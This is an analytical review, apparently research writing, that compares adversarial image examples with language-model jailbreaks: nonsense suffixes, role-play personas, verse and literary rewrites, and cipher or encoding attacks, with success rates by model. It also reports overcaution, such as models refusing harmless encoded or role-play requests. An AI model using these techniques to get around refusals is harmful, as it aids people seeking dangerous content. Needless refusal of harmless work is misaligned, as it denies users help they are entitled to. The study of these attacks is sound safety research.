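Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a classifier in the usual way, then altered each training picture very slightly so that the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

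Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the new network scored 87.9% and the one trained on the original data scored 96.6%. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real pictures.

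In that version, the researchers chose each new label at random. In a harder version, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a frog. A network that relied on the visible content of these training pictures would learn to call ordinary dogs frogs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, so the small alterations must have carried information about the new label that also holds for real pictures.

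### Objections and replies

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical respondents independently replicated the experiment, and that no attempt at replication failed. The researchers disagreed about what the result meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary visible patterns, enough for a network to learn from. Goh tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust patterns. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so leakage explains part of the random-label result. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for the ImageNet subset, so leakage may explain a larger share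 than that comparison suggests. With the fixed rule, the simple classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is the more reliable of the two.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, then collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on those unaltered pictures and wrong labels reached 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace's explanation is that a trained network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. If it calls a horse on green grass a frog, the label passes on the association between green and frogs, which is often correct. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description and argued that it supports their case, since a network can only pass on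 useful patterns if it relies on them. However, a green background is visible, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the patterns are imperceptible.

The most informative objection came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built attacks that fooled one network but that ten others, trained on the same data, still classified correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for standard attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new attacks, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with standard attacks. The network had learned from the pictures' visible content instead, so it labelled dogs as frogs.

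Nakkiran also constructed a task in which no fragile pattern exists. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can tell the two classes apart even when the pictures are changed by very large amounts. A network trained on this task was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed almost every answer.

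So accidental flaws exist. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never denied this and had claimed only that removing such flaws would not be enough. Their position seems stronger for image classifiers, because Nakkiran had to add a special objective to find attacks from which a new network learned nothing, whereas standard attacks used informative patterns by default.

### Three accounts and their predictions

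Interference is a third possibility. It resembles an accidental flaw, in that the network detects something that isn't there, but the features involved are all useful. The three accounts differ in what they lead us to expect:

| Account | Transfer to other networks | Look of the alteration | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaws | Rare, unless the same data produce the same flaw | Unrelated to the new class | Helps, by reducing memorisation |
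| Useful but fragile patterns | Common, since the patterns are in the data | Typical of the new class, though perhaps too faint to see | Little help if the new data contain the same patterns |
| Interference | Common where networks arrange their features alike | A mixture of properties, many unrelated to the new class | Helps if it includes the combinations that collide |

The transfer of attacks between networks suggests that they don't exploit flaws peculiar to one network. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares classifiers to hastily written computer programs, which are unlikely to share a bug. The comparison isn't decisive, because networks trained on the same data might acquire the same flaw. Ilyas and colleagues have more specific evidence. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also the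 ones that the original network's attacks fooled most often. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since networks learned almost nothing from them and the attacks almost never transferred.

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial changes look meaningful to people. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image did well above chance for most of the images tested. This suggests that the images bear some relation to their new class. Most alterations still look like noise, however. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) attributes this to fragile patterns that seem meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones. Gorton and Lewis attribute it to interference, since an attack that changes many unrelated features at once would have no recognisable subject.

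With more data, the network trained on black and white squares behaves as the accidental-flaw account predicts, because it is fragile only when it memorises noise. But Ilyas and colleagues also made a classifier more robust by rebuilding each training picture to keep mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. After ordinary training on these pictures, the new classifier resisted attacks on unmodified pictures fairly well. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation if filtering the patterns in the training pictures is enough to make a network more robust.

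Fragile patterns are harder to separate from interference, partly because "feature" has two meanings. Any direction in a layer defines a pattern in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because measuring the network's activations along it turns an input into a number. The network that detected sailing when only knitting and tax law were present is an example. If those two topics never occur together in its data, its sailing detector is always right on that data, so the pattern counts as useful. It also counts as fragile, because an attacker who can activate the overlapping features can make the detector wrong. Yet sailing itself is a robust property. The formal definition doesn't distinguish between fragility that comes from the world and fragility that comes from how the network stores the property. Nakkiran similarly complained that for every robust pattern there is a fragile one that agrees with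 it on all the data.

The mislabelled pictures provide some evidence. Ilyas and colleagues point out that if their attacks had only disturbed useless components mixed into good patterns, the new network would have learned the wrong associations and failed the test. Gorton and Lewis reply, without testing the idea, that interference involves components that are themselves useful, so an attack would contain combinations worth learning from. This explanation seems to require the new network to arrange its features much like the old one, since otherwise a combination that imitates a frog in one network wouldn't imitate a frog in the other.

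### Nonsense strings and what models find in them

The jailbreaks closest to adversarial images are strings of apparent nonsense that an automated search finds by measuring how each change affects the model's output. *Between the Bars* found that these gradient-based jailbreaks differ greatly from ordinary inputs. A clustering program separated them from strings of very similar meaning without being told which were which. In one comparison, the model was much less confident about what should come next after a real attack than after a copy with each word fragment replaced by its nearest neighbour. This lower confidence suggests the strings are out-of-distribution for pretraining, although later training also affects a model's confidence.

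However, the strings were similar in meaning to the outputs they produced. The changes they caused inside the model were also regular enough that the researchers could make it more or less susceptible by adjusting its activations directly. The researchers therefore describe these jailbreaks as "bugs" that induce "features".

This finding is compatible with the representation version of the claim about unusual combinations, but supports it only weakly. A search over arbitrary word fragments nearly always produces a strange string, whether or not the strangeness is why the string works. The "features" here are also changes in the network's activations, so the finding doesn't show that the strings contain patterns that are predictive in ordinary text, as Ilyas and colleagues showed for pictures.

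In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) garbled harmless passages, searching for versions that two small models could translate back into English. They then asked other models questions about the content. The passages described invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Five models that had played no part in the search answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for a control in which the words were shuffled and mixed with stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 54% for the garbled versions, 88% for the originals and 27% for the control. Text that looks like noise to people can evidently carry meaning that many models recover.

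Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models did about as well as models trained on readable instructions. This looks like the counterpart of the mislabelled-picture experiment, but it is less impressive because the models probably learned much from the answers alone. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B scored 58% after training on garbled instructions and 60% after training on blank ones, which served as a control.

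Zhao, Li and colleagues connected this idea to refusal in *Unleashing the Unseen*, where they extracted recurring features from harmless data and showed that these could be made to work as jailbreak strings. An effective string may therefore work by activating a familiar feature so strongly that it dominates the model's behaviour, without containing anything harmful or exploiting a random defect.

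None of these experiments shows whether jailbreaks alter fragile signs of harmfulness. To copy the picture experiment more closely, researchers could alter harmful requests until a model complied and harmless ones until it refused, then train a second model to give those same wrong responses. If the second model then refused ordinary harmful requests and answered ordinary harmless ones, the alterations must have carried real, if fragile, evidence of harm. If it answered the harmful requests and refused the harmless ones, the alterations would resemble the flaws Nakkiran described.

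### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied a much wider range of jailbreaks, most of them unlike nonsense strings. They applied 33 methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models. They measured a jailbreak's strength by scoring how harmful and helpful the replies were and averaging the scores.

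They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the other prompts with the closest activations in each model and checked how much the two lists overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

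To test whether similarity between models was a cause of jailbreaks transferring, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts in each of three pairs. They also trained the imitator on its own refusals to preserve them, but used none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator succeeded more often on the imitated model after this training.

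Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent their input, and that the failure of safety training to generalise out-of-distribution does not fully explain them. Their evidence does not establish that the representations are flawed, because two models can represent a request in the same way and both represent it correctly. Training one model to imitate another may also have passed on the second model's abilities and its way of following instructions. A model that acquires another's abilities but keeps its own refusals could end up with similar gaps in the coverage of its safety training. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that every jailbreak is specific to a single model.

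Similarity between two models can't be the only influence on transfer, because transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 nonsense strings for each of four small models. Strings made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string transferred from one to the other.

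Jailbreaks hidden in images, which target models that accept both images and text, can be even more specific. *FORCE* (2025) blended the activations from two such attacks on one model. Blends in the later layers still worked, but blends in the early layers failed, which suggests that each attack depended on its own narrow set of early features. According to the paper, this dependence is why such attacks fail to generalise to other models. These attacks look more like the flaws Nakkiran described than like evidence of a shared pattern.

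### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An adversarial image succeeds if a classifier mislabels it, but a jailbreak also requires the model to give an on-topic answer. A model's ability to read unusual inputs can therefore help a jailbreak succeed, whereas more accurate perception would defeat an attack on a classifier.

An image classifier trained only to label images also has no competing objectives, so experiments on classifiers provide no evidence about whether some jailbreaks work by setting a model's objectives against each other.

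The argument about fragile patterns may apply to language models better than the argument about perception does. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues report that two of the respondents see fragile patterns as one case of models' general tendency to rely on superficial correlations. Safety training could encourage this tendency. Suppose that in the quiz assistant's safety examples, nearly every forbidden request mentions a question number and almost no permitted request does. Because the number predicts so well when to refuse, the assistant may come to depend on it. A user who asks for a knitting pattern that contains the answers, without mentioning a number, would then get past the refusal even if the assistant understands exactly what the user wants.

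Here the strange combination matters only because it happens to leave out the cue. A plain rewording without the number, such as "what should I write in the last box?", ought to work just as well. If strange prompts succeed more often than ordinary ones that remove the same cues, the combination itself must contribute something. More training data would help only if it broke the link between the number and refusal. Another thousand forbidden requests with question numbers would strengthen the assistant's reliance on the numbers, while a few dozen without them might teach it to rely on something else.

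## Does role-play work because it is unfamiliar or because it sets goals in conflict?

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character or puts the harmful request inside a story. This could work because the prompt is unfamiliar or because it sets the model's goals in conflict. The many published schemes for classifying jailbreaks put role-play in different classes, so they don't settle why it works.

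### One prompt, several classes

Wei and colleagues sorted jailbreak techniques by supposed cause. One famous prompt from 2022 tells the model to play a character free of all restrictions. They classified it under competing objectives because it contains many instructions about how to play the part.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreaks into seven families. It matches its goal-conflict family with competing objectives and its obfuscation family with mismatched generalisation. Role-play is in a separate family for impersonation and fiction. A prompt that asks the model to play an unrestricted character falls partly in that family and partly in the goal-conflict family.

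*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) sorts the parts of a prompt by what they do for the attacker. It covers text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions, which includes jailbreaks. A story wrapped around a request is a "carrier", harmless-looking content that brings the request in. Adopting a persona is "privilege escalation", because it changes what the model will do. McHugh therefore separates stories from personas, while Giarrusso and colleagues keep them in one family. In McHugh's scheme, switching languages can hide a request from filters, and it can also mark where a new set of instructions begins.

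Real attacks are even harder to attribute to one cause. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Impersonation or fiction appeared in 51% of them, and conversations that used any technique combined about 1.8 families of techniques on average. Attacks that included impersonation or fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for goal conflict, 9.4% for obfuscation and 6.4% for requests with no technique. These figures are not enough to rank the causes, because the same conversation often counts towards several families and the students chose their own techniques for tasks that differed greatly in difficulty.

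The labels do help with detection. When Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 91 successful jailbreak attempts, it detected 66% of them without the taxonomy and 78% with it. McHugh takes this as support for structured labels in general, but not for any particular set of them. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 recovered on average only 26% of the families that human annotators had assigned. The labels are also weak evidence about what happened in the model.

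### Swapping the character

Role-play resembles much of a language model's pretraining data, which contains a great deal of fiction, drama and dialogue, including many characters who do bad things. If unfamiliarity explains why role-play jailbreaks work, the gap must be in the coverage of safety training, which may include few harmful requests set inside stories.

On the competing-objectives account, role-play works because of the part the model plays. Suppose a user asks the quiz assistant to play a student who has stolen the answer sheet and is about to read it to a friend. The assistant would have to drop the character and end the scene to refuse.

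Both accounts predict that this prompt will work, but they diverge when the prompt changes. The user could keep the scene and the instruction to stay in character but make the character a strict invigilator. The scene would be about as unusual as before, yet the reply that fits the character would now be a refusal. In their pure forms, the accounts predict:

| What the quiz assistant receives | If unfamiliarity is the cause | If conflicting goals are the cause |
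|---|---|---|
| A scene in which it plays the student | Gives the answers | Gives the answers |
| The same scene, in which it plays the invigilator | Gives the answers | Refuses |
| The scene as background, then a plain request | Gives the answers | Refuses |
| A plain request with an instruction that conflicts with refusing | Refuses | Gives the answers |

In practice, these would be differences in rates, and both causes could contribute. But most studies of role-play only compare something like the top row with a plain request, so the setting and the instructions change together.

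The side effects of further safety training offer another test of the two explanations. If role-play works because safety training didn't cover it, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests inside stories should still be willing to play harmless characters. If it works because staying in character conflicts with refusing, the model might refuse more of those requests only by becoming less willing to play any character.

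### What happened in 2023

Wei and colleagues' results include an early case of the second outcome. They tested four role-play prompts popular on a jailbreak-sharing site. On their main set of 32 harmful requests, three prompts succeeded against GPT-4 between 50% and 75% of the time, and the fourth never did. The same three succeeded between 78% and 97% of the time against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. So role-play didn't depend on abilities that only GPT-4 had, though OpenAI had also put more safety training into GPT-4.

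Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on Claude v1.3 failed, although their detailed results show that one variant, which added another technique, succeeded on 9% of requests. On a larger set of 317 requests, one of the prompts that worked best on GPT-4 got it to comply with 86% of them but never worked on Claude.

But Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control, a simple question about a mythical creature placed inside the same role-play prompts. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it had apparently learned to refuse prompts that looked like these regardless of the request inside them. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

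This result fits the coverage version, since the weakness went away after a developer added examples of a certain kind, but it also fits the competing-objectives account. A model that rejects the whole role-play has no character to maintain, so no other goal conflicts with refusing. It would be more informative if a model answered the question about the creature in character and still refused the harmful requests.

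### Characters as directions inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how personas affect the activations of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and swarms. For each character, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model actually took on the role.

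The averages differed along a few directions. In all three models, the direction with the largest differences ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The characters fell in almost the same order along this direction in each model, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's ordinary replies, as the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be, lay close to the professional end.

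Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between two averages:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the characters it fully adopted. How far a reply's activations extend along *v* measures how close the model is to its usual character.

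The axis seems to come mostly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, the main directions were nearly identical. They also added the axis to the activations of two such models as the models completed sentences about themselves. This made the models describe supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Later training appears to have selected and adjusted a type of character that the model had already learned. It is therefore hard to argue that personas confuse a model because they are unfamiliar.

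Personas are also very effective as jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 prompts from an existing collection, each of which paired a harmful question with a character likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end while the models wrote reduced the harmful answers significantly. Often the models redirected the answer to something harmless instead of refusing outright.

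The researchers then tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when the model strays too far from its usual character. If *v* has length one, the rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

where τ is the lowest permitted reading. If τ is 5 and the activations read 3 along the axis, the rule adds 2*v* and brings the reading up to 5. A reading of 7 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues applied this at several layers of Qwen and Llama, with τ close to the typical reading for ordinary assistant replies. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

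So the shift in character is part of the cause, but probably not all of it, because a 60% reduction from rates that high still leaves between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks working.

Another of their experiments comes close to swapping the student for the invigilator. They had the models take on a role and answer an innocent question, then asked a harmful one in the next turn. The further a model had moved from the Assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance explained at most about a quarter of the variation, and the choice of character mattered a good deal. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although the two lie at similar distances from the Assistant.

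This counts against the idea that unfamiliarity alone is enough to make role-play work. If it were, the angel should have been about as dangerous as the demon. The test is rough, because distance along the axis doesn't measure how rare a role is in safety training, and the comparison covers only one pair of characters.

Models can also leave the Assistant character when nothing in the input is strange. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations on four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away. Therapy-like conversations are familiar material, since pretraining data contains many examples of people talking about their troubles.

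These results give little support to the representation version of the claim, in which the model misreads an odd combination, because a model that plays a demon convincingly has understood what the user wants. They are less decisive between coverage and conflict, which are hard to separate here. Safety training mostly shows the assistant refusing, and seldom shows a pirate or a demon doing so, so the model may have learned refusal as a trait of one character. This could equally be described as a gap in coverage, because training didn't teach other characters to refuse, or as a conflict, because the instruction to be the demon overrides the character that refuses. The angel result suggests that conflict is part of the explanation, since a gap alone should affect good and bad characters alike.

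### Harmful requests in verse

Verse should be a better test of unfamiliarity than role-play, because a poem can change the style of a request without assigning the model a character or telling it to obey special rules. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested requests written as poems on 25 models from nine developers.

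Bisconti and colleagues began with 20 poems they wrote themselves, in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 and GPT-5 nano to none. The researchers didn't report how the models answered the same requests in prose, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

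Their larger experiment does have a control. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from a public safety benchmark and had another model, DeepSeek R1, turn each into a poem. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose to 43% for the verse. The increase varied enormously between developers:

| Developer | Prose | Verse | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62.1 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 56.9 |
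| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 6.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 even did slightly better on verse than on prose. Poetry is presumably about equally common in different developers' pretraining data, so a fault from pretraining should have affected these models more evenly. The uneven results suggest differences in safety training, or in other safeguards that the developers run alongside their models.

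Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist better because they fail to understand the request in a poem. The GPT-5 results fit this explanation. The full model gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the converted poems, the mini version to 3.7% and the nano to 1.5%. OpenAI's two open models show the opposite pattern, with the smaller giving unsafe answers to 23.3% and the larger to 8.9%.

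Readers have reason to be careful with the absolute figures. Three AI judges decided most of the labels, and they counted a compliant reply as unsafe even if it contained no useful detail, which is a looser standard than a strict attack success rate would use. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound, but in the same passage they note that AI judges tend to overstate harm. Parts of the paper's text also disagree with its detailed results. For instance, the text gives 45–55% for the Claude models on the handwritten poems, but the individual figures range from 10% to 45%.

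The larger difficulty is that a poem changes more than style. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate metre, figurative language, word choice or narrative. An outside response, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), calls the approach a "quasi-method", though it agrees that the results fit the idea that safeguards don't generalise beyond instructional prose.

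*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up in which several of the same researchers tried to separate these factors in one model, Qwen3-14B. They again compared benchmark prompts with versions that DeepSeek R1 had put into verse, and unsafe answers rose from 10% to 47%. But the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the researchers had told DeepSeek R1 to mask the original request. A model might miss a deliberately disguised request even in prose.

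The researchers then added and removed poetic devices one at a time, testing each change on 30 pairs of prompts. No single device was necessary or sufficient. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of 30 poems that had worked, and adding rhyme to prose led to unsafe answers for 7 of 30 prompts that had been refused. When the researchers examined those seven, they found that the change came from word choice rather than the rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that usually prompt a refusal with milder synonyms.

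Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the vocabulary directly by moving the openly harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the results consistently, while exchanging more neutral words did not. The finding resembles the quiz assistant that learned to refuse any request that mentions a question number. Much of the apparent effect of unfamiliar style may come from the absence of a familiar warning sign. The researchers conclude that a successful prompt combines a sufficiently odd style with softer wording.

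A small set of results in the same paper supports the sceptical reading. People judged Qwen3-14B's answers to 20 matched pairs of poems and prose prompts, which covered the same four areas of risk as the original handwritten poems. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. This is the closest comparison to the control that the first study lacked, and it shows almost no effect of verse. It covers only one model, and 20 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result fits poorly with a jump from 10% to 47%.

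Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested whether the model distinguishes poetry from prose. They summarised its attention to earlier words as it wrote and trained a simple classifier on the summaries. The classifier told verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but correctly predicted whether the answer would be unsafe only about two-thirds of the time. Punctuation contributed most to separating verse from prose, so the higher score may reflect little more than layout. Still, there is no sign that the model fails to distinguish them.

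### Literary rewrites on newer models

The same group has since extended the approach beyond verse. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful prompts in five literary or scholarly styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic language and stream of consciousness, and tested them on 31 models. The models gave unsafe answers to the original prompts 3.8% of the time and to the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. Theological debate was the most effective style, at 65%, and stream of consciousness the least effective, at 37%.

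These results, from April 2026, still differed widely between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9% of the rewritten prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 to 16%, GPT-5.4 to 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73%. Newer flagship models have come out since. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because Galisai and colleagues told their AI judges to mark any doubtful answer as unsafe.

GPT-5.4's 30% is well above the 6% that GPT-5 scored on verse, and Claude Opus shows a similar difference between versions 4.1 and 4.6. The prompts differ, so the higher scores don't mean that the models got worse. Each rewritten prompt also sets the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting or translating the text, that it can complete only by spelling out the harmful content. Galisai and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to exploit both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

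This is a reasonable measure of how easily safeguards fail, but the benchmark has the same ambiguity as the original role-play prompts, because the higher rates could come from the stranger styles or from the added task. Separating the two would take one test that pairs the rewritten texts with a plain question instead of the task, and another that keeps the task but leaves the text in ordinary prose.

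## Why do ciphers and encoded text weaken refusal?

Unlike a rewrite in verse, an encoding changes only the characters of a request, and anyone who knows the scheme can recover the original exactly. Ciphers therefore come closer than literary rewrites to testing the effect of unfamiliar form alone. They test the claim about combinations less directly, because an obscure cipher is rare whatever the message is about.

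### Reading a message in code

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, give the example of a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so "The sun rises in the east" becomes "Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw". Pretraining data probably includes many puzzles and web pages that print coded text beside the plain version, and a large model can learn the mapping from them much as it learns to translate. Its training to follow instructions then extends to coded text, so it can answer a coded question about where the sun rises even if nobody trained it on coded questions.

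Refusal may not extend to coded requests. Suppose the quiz assistant's developers wrote all their examples of forbidden requests in plain English. If the assistant learned to refuse whenever certain words appear, as the verse experiments suggest a model can, it will help with a coded request, which contains none of those words. It should refuse the coded request, once it has worked out what the request means, if it learned instead to refuse whenever someone wants the answers.

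So the result depends on the model's reading ability as well as its safety training. A model that can't decode the text gives no useful answer. One that can decode it may answer without refusing, and one with broader safety training may decode it and refuse. If we ignore lucky guesses, the attack success rate is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{attack success rate}=P(\text{decodes})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{decodes})$$

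A model scores 10% whether it decodes a tenth of the requests and answers all of those, or decodes every request and answers a tenth, but its safeguards are much better in the second case.

### From Base64 to invented ciphers

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, refused two and gave unclear replies to 29. The more capable GPT-4 answered 11 and refused 21. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fewer because it mostly failed to understand the requests.

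GPT-4 answered only five of 32 requests encoded in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, but it refused just seven, and the other 20 replies were unclear. Excluding unclear replies, it answered 42% of the ROT13 requests and 34% of the Base64 ones. These results don't suggest that GPT-4's safeguards worked better on ROT13, though the numbers are too small to rank the two schemes, and a model can refuse text that it can't read.

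However, unfamiliar input alone did not produce most of the Base64 effect. When only the request was in Base64 and the reply could be in ordinary text, GPT-4's rate fell from 34% to 9%, and Claude v1.3's fell from 38% to zero. The rates for plain requests were 3% and zero, respectively.

Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improved, since each new skill gives safety training more to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

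Two years later, Maskey and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on nine ciphers and encodings, scoring from 0 to 1 how accurately each model recovered harmless text. With the Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o scored 0.96, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. No model scored above 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but uncommon and makes a text about eight times as long, measured in the word fragments that models process. They concluded that models decode only the schemes that occur in their pretraining data.

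Smaller open models still have trouble with common ciphers and encodings. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Two Qwen 2.5 models could read Base64, and their answers to about a fifth of 150 requests exceeded a low threshold of harmfulness.

The largest models have since passed the limit that Maskey and colleagues described. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that recent models from three developers could converse in newly invented ciphers and refused harmful requests less reliably when they did, while older models produced gibberish. An invented cipher is out-of-distribution for both pretraining and safety training, so these models must have applied a general rule-following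 skill to text unlike any they had seen. Wei and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which abilities extend to new inputs before refusal does.

### Models that refuse the code itself

Some models refuse more when text is in code. Maskey and colleagues also asked their five models to decode harmful sentences without acting on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99% of harmless texts in Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful instructions. The word overlap between its answers and the originals fell by about as much, which suggests that it refused to decode many of the harmful ones. GPT-4o's exact matches fell from 90% to 76%, but its word overlap hardly changed, so most of its failures were probably small decoding errors. Claude's safety training evidently applied to some coded text, although Maskey and colleagues count refusing to decode a sentence as excessive caution.

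A high refusal rate can also mean that a model has stopped paying attention to the request. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and replaced some of the letters with near-identical letters from another alphabet. All four models could read nearly all of the altered text. These are the shares of requests they refused:

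| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On encoded text, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals are no evidence that it recognised any harm. Qwen still distinguished between the two, though less well than in plain text. A study that sent only harmful requests would miss this difference and rate all four models about equally safe on encoded text.

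Each encoded prompt also included a statement that its content was encoded. When Zhang and colleagues put the same statement around ordinary text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests and Qwen refused 12%. This text needed no decoding, so Llama was reacting mostly to the statement. Like the quiz assistant that depends on question numbers, Llama relied on a superficial cue, but here the cue caused too much refusal.

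The results changed with a second encoding, which used the bold letters that mathematicians use as symbols. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Tülu refused 44% and 6%. Tülu could read this text perfectly, yet it refused less than half as many harmful requests as it had in plain English. So one model can refuse too much in one unfamiliar script and too little in another. This doesn't fit well with any theory in which unfamiliar text simply weakens refusal, but patchy safety training would produce this pattern.

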